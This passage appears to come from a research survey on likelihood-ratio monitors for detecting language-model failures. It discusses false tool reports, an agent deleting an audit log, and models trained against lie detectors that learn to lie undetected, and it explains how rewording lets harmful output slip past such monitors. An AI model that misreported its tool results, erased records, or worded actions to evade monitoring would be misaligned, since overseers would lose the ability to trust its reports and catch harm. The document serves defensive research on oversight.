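In one of MOOD's examples, a user asks for a workout playlist. The tool that should create it returns an error, and the assistant replies, "Great news! Your playlist 'Gym Beats' has been created successfully". Only a few tokens are out of place, and the reply would be harmless if the tool had worked.

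Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, which dilutes those tokens. Suppose safe conversations of 300 tokens have an average surprise, or negative log-probability, of 1.5 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between conversations. A 1% false positive rate then puts the threshold at about 2.08 nats per token.

| Conversation | Extra surprise | New average | Perplexity | Flagged? |
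|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tool report | 5 nats on each of 10 tokens | 1.67 | 5.3 | No |
| Flattering reply | 2 nats on each of 100 tokens | 2.17 | 8.7 | Yes |

Each odd token in the tool report is much more surprising than any token in the flattering reply, but the odd tokens are too few to move the average past the threshold. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked at individual tokens.

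Averaging would also dilute a likelihood ratio, but a CUSUM score would preserve a jump at a single token. Suppose that after an error, a reference trained on false tool reports gives the word "Great" a probability of 0.5, and an honest reference gives it 0.005. That token alone adds 4.6 to the log-likelihood ratio. False tool reports are a promising case for a two-model monitor because the error message is in the context, so both references can condition on it.

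### False alarms on harmless text

A detector of unfamiliar text also flags unfamiliar text that is harmless. To measure this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With activation distance | 98.4% |
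| With both | 97.8% |

Perplexity produced about eleven times the intended rate of false alarms. The detector based on activations flagged nearly everything, but adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to its reference data cut its false alarm rate to 7.6% and left recall on failures almost unchanged. This fix takes little work once someone has noticed the false alarms and checked that the conversations are harmless, but the operator would have to repeat it for each new kind of harmless text.

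Comparing two models might prevent some of these alarms, because the difficulty of Swahili could cancel in the ratio, as the effect of an image's background does when the ratio uses a background model. The difficulty would cancel only partly if fine-tuning had changed the two models' ability in Swahili by different amounts.

### The missing test

A literature search found no test of a two-model likelihood ratio on deception or on failures that the monitor's designers had not foreseen. The jailbreak tests in *Blink of an eye* are the closest direct evidence. Min and colleagues list four earlier methods as the closest to their own runtime monitor. They describe only one of these, CleanGen, as running a trusted reference model alongside the monitored one, and it targets backdoors.

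*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares pairs of models by retraining them. In each pair, one model shows a behavior only in narrow situations, such as omitting risks or avoiding shutdown, and the other is a control. Both then train on 450 open examples of the behavior, with only a small share of their parameters free to change. For all five behaviors tested, the model that already had the behavior was faster than the control at learning to show it broadly. For most of them, the difference was clearest when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change. The method could help an auditor find a hidden tendency before release, but it does not score individual answers while a model runs.

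Researchers could run the missing test with existing data. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on false tool reports and another on honest reports of the same errors, then score MOOD's other failures at a 1% false positive rate. Including honest and dishonest uses of the same sentence in the test would show whether the ratio responds to the lie or only to its wording.

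## Failures from wording, unequal ability and training pressure

A language model assigns probability to exact strings of words, but people can express most ideas in many ways. Two answers with the same meaning can therefore get very different scores, even when both models in the ratio work as intended.

### One meaning, many wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may favor the right idea but give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is not on the list, leaving little for "Whirlpool bath". *Surface-form competition* is this splitting of a fixed amount of probability among different wordings of the same meaning.

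Trivial changes in wording can have a large effect on the probability a model assigns. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 as the reason a bar closed, and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first about 55 times as probable. When Holtzman and colleagues had the model predict the bar's closing from the time instead, the log-probability was about −12 in both cases.

In a likelihood ratio, this effect cancels only if both models divide probability among the wordings in the same way. A text's probability is the probability of its meaning times the probability of that wording given the meaning, so:

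log-likelihood ratio = log ratio for the meaning + log ratio for the wording

Suppose an AI agent can tell another program to destroy the record of a mistake. The skewed reference gives this instruction 20% of the time and the trusted reference 2%. Nearly all of the skewed reference's training examples used the word "delete".

| Wording | Skewed reference | Trusted reference | Ratio | Log of the ratio |
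|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete the audit log" | 0.120 | 0.002 | 60 | 4.1 |
| "Clear the audit log" | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.33 | −1.1 |
| All other wordings | 0.078 | 0.012 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| The instruction in any wording | 0.200 | 0.020 | 10 | 2.3 |

The first two instructions do the same harm, but one looks like strong evidence of misbehavior and the other like evidence against it. If the monitored model words the instruction as the trusted reference does, the wording term averages −1.1, and the average score drops from 2.3 to 1.2. This is a real risk when the trusted reference is closely related to the monitored model and the skewed reference was trained on another model's examples.

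The implicit rewards that ranked only 2% of paraphrased pairs correctly were an extreme case of this weakness. Razin and colleagues also prove that, for one-token answers, training does not change the difference in reward between any two unseen answers if it changes only the layer that turns activations into token scores. Accuracy on those answers therefore stays at 50%. Removing the reference model from the score did not eliminate the gap with explicit reward models, so the weakness seems to come from using token probabilities at all, not from dividing one model's probabilities by another's.

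One remedy is to add up the probabilities of equivalent wordings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes making predictions by comparing the total probabilities of groups of equivalent answers. In the example, adding only the two quoted wordings gives a ratio of 0.122/0.008, or about 15, which is much closer to 10 than the ratio for either wording alone. For longer answers, the operator would need another model to write paraphrases and would have to score them all. The problem is smaller for narrow outputs, such as a choice between a few tools, because they leave little room for rewording.

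To correct for how rare a phrase is in general, Holtzman and colleagues divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as the word "because". Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, scoring answers by this ratio was the best or tied-for-best method on 63% to 87% of the test sets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 33% to 58% but lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of plausible continuations, from 58% to 54%.

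An operator could correct a monitor the same way, by subtracting the text's log-likelihood ratio after a neutral prompt from its ratio after the real prompt. This would cancel a skewed reference's constant bias toward "delete". It would also cancel any tendency to misbehave that doesn't depend on the prompt, so it suits detecting failures that occur only in particular situations.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, use entropy to make a score less sensitive to rewording. If a paraphrase makes a token's probability γ times smaller, its log-probability falls by log γ, however large γ is. They prove that the entropy of the model's prediction at that position changes by only a limited amount if the token was already improbable. But entropy depends on everything the model might have written at that position, so it cannot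 distinguish a harmful token from a harmless one there. It could therefore supplement a likelihood ratio but not replace it.

### When an average reverses the evidence

Long answers dilute a short signal, as the false tool reports did, but averaging can also do something worse. Suppose harmful answers score higher than harmless ones in both prose and code, and also contain more code:

| | Average score in prose | Average score in code | Share of code | Average over all tokens |
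|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.30 | −0.10 | 80% | −0.02 |
| Harmless answers | 0.20 | −0.20 | 20% | 0.12 |

Over all tokens, the harmful answers score lower, an example of *Simpson's paradox*. Similarly, a hospital can have a better survival rate than another for both mild and severe cases but a worse rate overall, because a larger share of its cases are severe.

This reversal could not occur if the two models matched the true distributions of harmful and harmless text, because the log-likelihood ratio would then average above zero on harmful text and below zero on harmless text. It happens because the models are imperfect and their errors differ between kinds of text.

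Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues found a similar problem in detectors based on the assumption that machine-written text is more probable than human writing (*Log-Likelihood, Simpson's Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, 2026). They sorted the tokens of 4,000 texts into 50 clusters according to a scoring model's activations. Overall, GPT-5.4 tokens averaged a log-probability of −3.05 and human tokens −3.22. The gap was wider in the largest cluster (−1.18 against −1.78) but reversed in another (−4.65 against −4.13). Scores differed more between clusters than between human and machine text. Kempton and colleagues use "Simpson's paradox" loosely, to include cases like this one where pooling only weakens the signal.

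Their correction calibrates each token's score before adding it up:

1. A small scoring model reads the text and gives each token an ordinary score, such as its log-probability.
2. The software summarizes the token's context in 30 numbers, 25 from the scoring model's activations and 5 from the probabilities of its top candidates for the next token.
3. Small neural networks, trained on human and machine text, predict which scores each kind of text would have in that context.
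4. The token contributes the log of how probable its score is for human text minus the log of how probable it is for machine text.

In the prose and code example, suppose token scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. If positive means harmful, a raw score of zero contributes 0.06 in code, where zero is high even for a harmful answer, and −0.10 in prose, where zero is low even for a harmless one. Each token then adds 0.02 on average in harmful answers and subtracts 0.02 in harmless ones, regardless of how much of the answer is code.

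Calibration raised the AUROC in all 30 of Kempton and colleagues' comparisons. On text from GPT-5.4, the AUROC of plain log-probability rose from 0.56 to 0.92, and that of a version of Fast-DetectGPT rose from 0.63 to 0.85. Some of this gain must come from the training data, since the calibrated detectors were trained on about 2,000 labeled texts per source and most of the uncalibrated ones were trained on none. The gains were also smaller on subjects missing from the training data. A monitor calibrated this way would need labeled examples of misbehavior, and might do poorly on kinds missing from those examples.

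*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) argues that more probable texts can be better individually, even though collections with a higher average probability are worse on average. A score that correctly ranks several models by their average harmfulness may therefore still rank single answers incorrectly.

### Stronger and weaker models

A reference model that is less capable than the monitored model finds some of its best work improbable. In this example with invented token probabilities, both references are weak:

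| Token from | Monitored model | Weak trusted reference | Weak skewed reference | Monitored / trusted | Skewed / trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer to a hard problem | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 90 | 1 |
| Clumsy misconduct | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 250 | 150 |
| Competent misconduct | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 400 | 1.5 |

The monitored-minus-trusted score is high in all three rows, so a threshold of 20 raises a false alarm on the correct answer. The skewed-minus-trusted score avoids this because both references give the answer a low probability. But it misses the competent misconduct for the same reason. The skewed reference has learned to misbehave only as well as a weak model can, so it gives that misconduct a low probability too.

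Contrastive decoding in effect scores text as a monitor with a weak reference would, by subtracting the trusted model's log-likelihood from the monitored model's, but it prefers text with a high score. Ordinary sampled text averaged 0.59 per token in the original experiments, so at that rate a 200-token answer with nothing wrong with it would have a log-likelihood ratio of 118.

Machine-text detectors provide some indirect evidence, because they often use an old or small model to score text from a newer one. In one set of results in *When Less is More* (2026), detection averaged 0.81 across five generators when each scored its own text and 0.54 when the weaker GPT-2 scored it. In another set, the choice of scorer made almost no difference (0.38 and 0.37).

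Kempton and colleagues report that Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.96 on GPT-3.5 to 0.79 on GPT-4 and 0.63 on GPT-5.4. Their explanation is that newer models are less overconfident and so favor the most probable tokens less, but the drop also looks like the effect of a growing gap in ability. The texts from the three models also differ in subject and prompts. Binoculars, a detector that compares two models, had an AUROC between 0.29 and 0.69 on six sets of text from recent models. Using a second model therefore did not make detection reliable when neither model resembled the one that wrote the text.

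The best evidence that a weak reference can still work comes from DALD, a method that fine-tunes the scoring model to imitate the generator. On the same six sets, it scored 0.85 to 0.97, while Fast-DetectGPT without this step scored 0.54 to 0.80. The scoring model had only 125 million parameters, and fine-tuning cannot have made it nearly as able as GPT-5.4, but it apparently learned enough of GPT-5.4's writing habits to recognize them. Such habits are easier to recognize than a well-planned deception, so this result supports fine-tuning a trusted reference on the monitored model's harmless answers more than it supports using a weak skewed reference.

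Razin and colleagues' theory also allows that weak skewed references could still work. They prove that a model's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if training raises the total probability of correct answers by no more than a constant factor. A skewed reference that raises a clever plan's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion still gives it a ratio of 10. But the reference has to learn from examples which plans to raise, and at such low probabilities small errors in either model can outweigh the difference.

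The safest remedy is to build both references from the monitored model, so that all three have similar abilities. If only a weaker reference is available, the operator should include harmless expert-level work when setting the threshold. Otherwise the false positive rate will look low on easy conversations but be higher on the tasks where people most need a strong model.

### Training against the score

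A developer who can detect bad answers will be tempted to train the model to stop giving them. This training may improve the model's behavior, or it may only teach the model to write answers that score well.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this with about 65,000 conversations. Each had a truthful answer and a lie that contradicted facts given earlier in the conversation. A lie detector trained on 5% of the data flagged suspected lies in the rest. Flagged answers went to a simulated expert, who preferred the truth, and unflagged answers went to a cheaper labeler who could be fooled by lies. The resulting labels ranked the lie above the truth 73% of the time when the detector missed it and 12% of the time when the detector flagged it.

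At these rates, the labels favor the truth on average whenever the detector catches more than 38% of lies. Yet reinforcement learning with GRPO produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from their rewards, so training can reinforce the lies that the detector misses. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

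Cundy and Gleave found three conditions that favored honesty:

- The detector catches most lies, preferably over 90%.
- Training leaves the model little room to explore, as DPO does.
- A strong KL penalty keeps the model close to an honest starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero.

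Evasion was sometimes only partial. One model, trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies, lied in 93% of its answers. Nearly all of these lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but raised more false alarms.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the reinforcement learning with larger models and held the KL divergence from the starting model near 0.15. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers with undetected lies fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend was robust only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies. Larger models also began reinforcement learning with fewer undetected lies, and the limit on KL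 divergence helped keep the number low.

The detector's training data mattered as much as its accuracy. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, when set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of conversation flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. When an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its own answers but the detector was trained on other models' text, the detector flagged over half of the truthful answers at high detection rates.

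These detectors use activations, so applying the results to likelihood ratios is an inference. It is more plausible because the detectors always use the original model's activations, not those of the model in training, so their scores depend only on the conversation's text. A skewed-minus-trusted ratio between two fixed references also depends only on the text. In both cases, the model in training can lower its score only by writing something different.

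For a ratio, the formula shows what training would favor. Suppose a developer penalizes the skewed-minus-trusted score with weight λ and limits change with a KL penalty of weight β. By the same algebra that leads to DPO, the best solution is:

trained(answer) ∝ original(answer) × [trusted(answer) / skewed(answer)]^(λ/β)

This is the DExperts steering formula applied to whole answers, and it favors innocent wording as well as innocent content. In the audit log example, suppose that λ equals β and that the original model gives the harmful instruction in 10% of its answers, 9% with "delete" and 1% with "clear". Suppose also that every harmless answer has a ratio of 0.82.

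| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete the audit log" (ratio 60) | 9% | 0.1% |
| "Clear the audit log" (ratio 0.33) | 1% | 2.6% |
| Harmful instructions in total | 10% | 2.8% |

Training removes most of the harm, but a monitor with a threshold of 20 then misses nearly all that remains, so undetected harm rises from 1% to 2.6%. A developer who looked only at the monitor's alarms would conclude that the problem was almost gone.

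The practical remedy, which Cundy and Gleave also recommend, is to keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for checking. For likelihood ratios, this could be a second pair of reference models trained on different examples with different wording, since a pair that favored the same wording would miss the same answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their detector only to label data, never as a direct reward, to reduce the pressure to evade it. Their conversations would also suit a first test of a likelihood ratio under training pressure, because every lie contradicts earlier text that a reference model can read.
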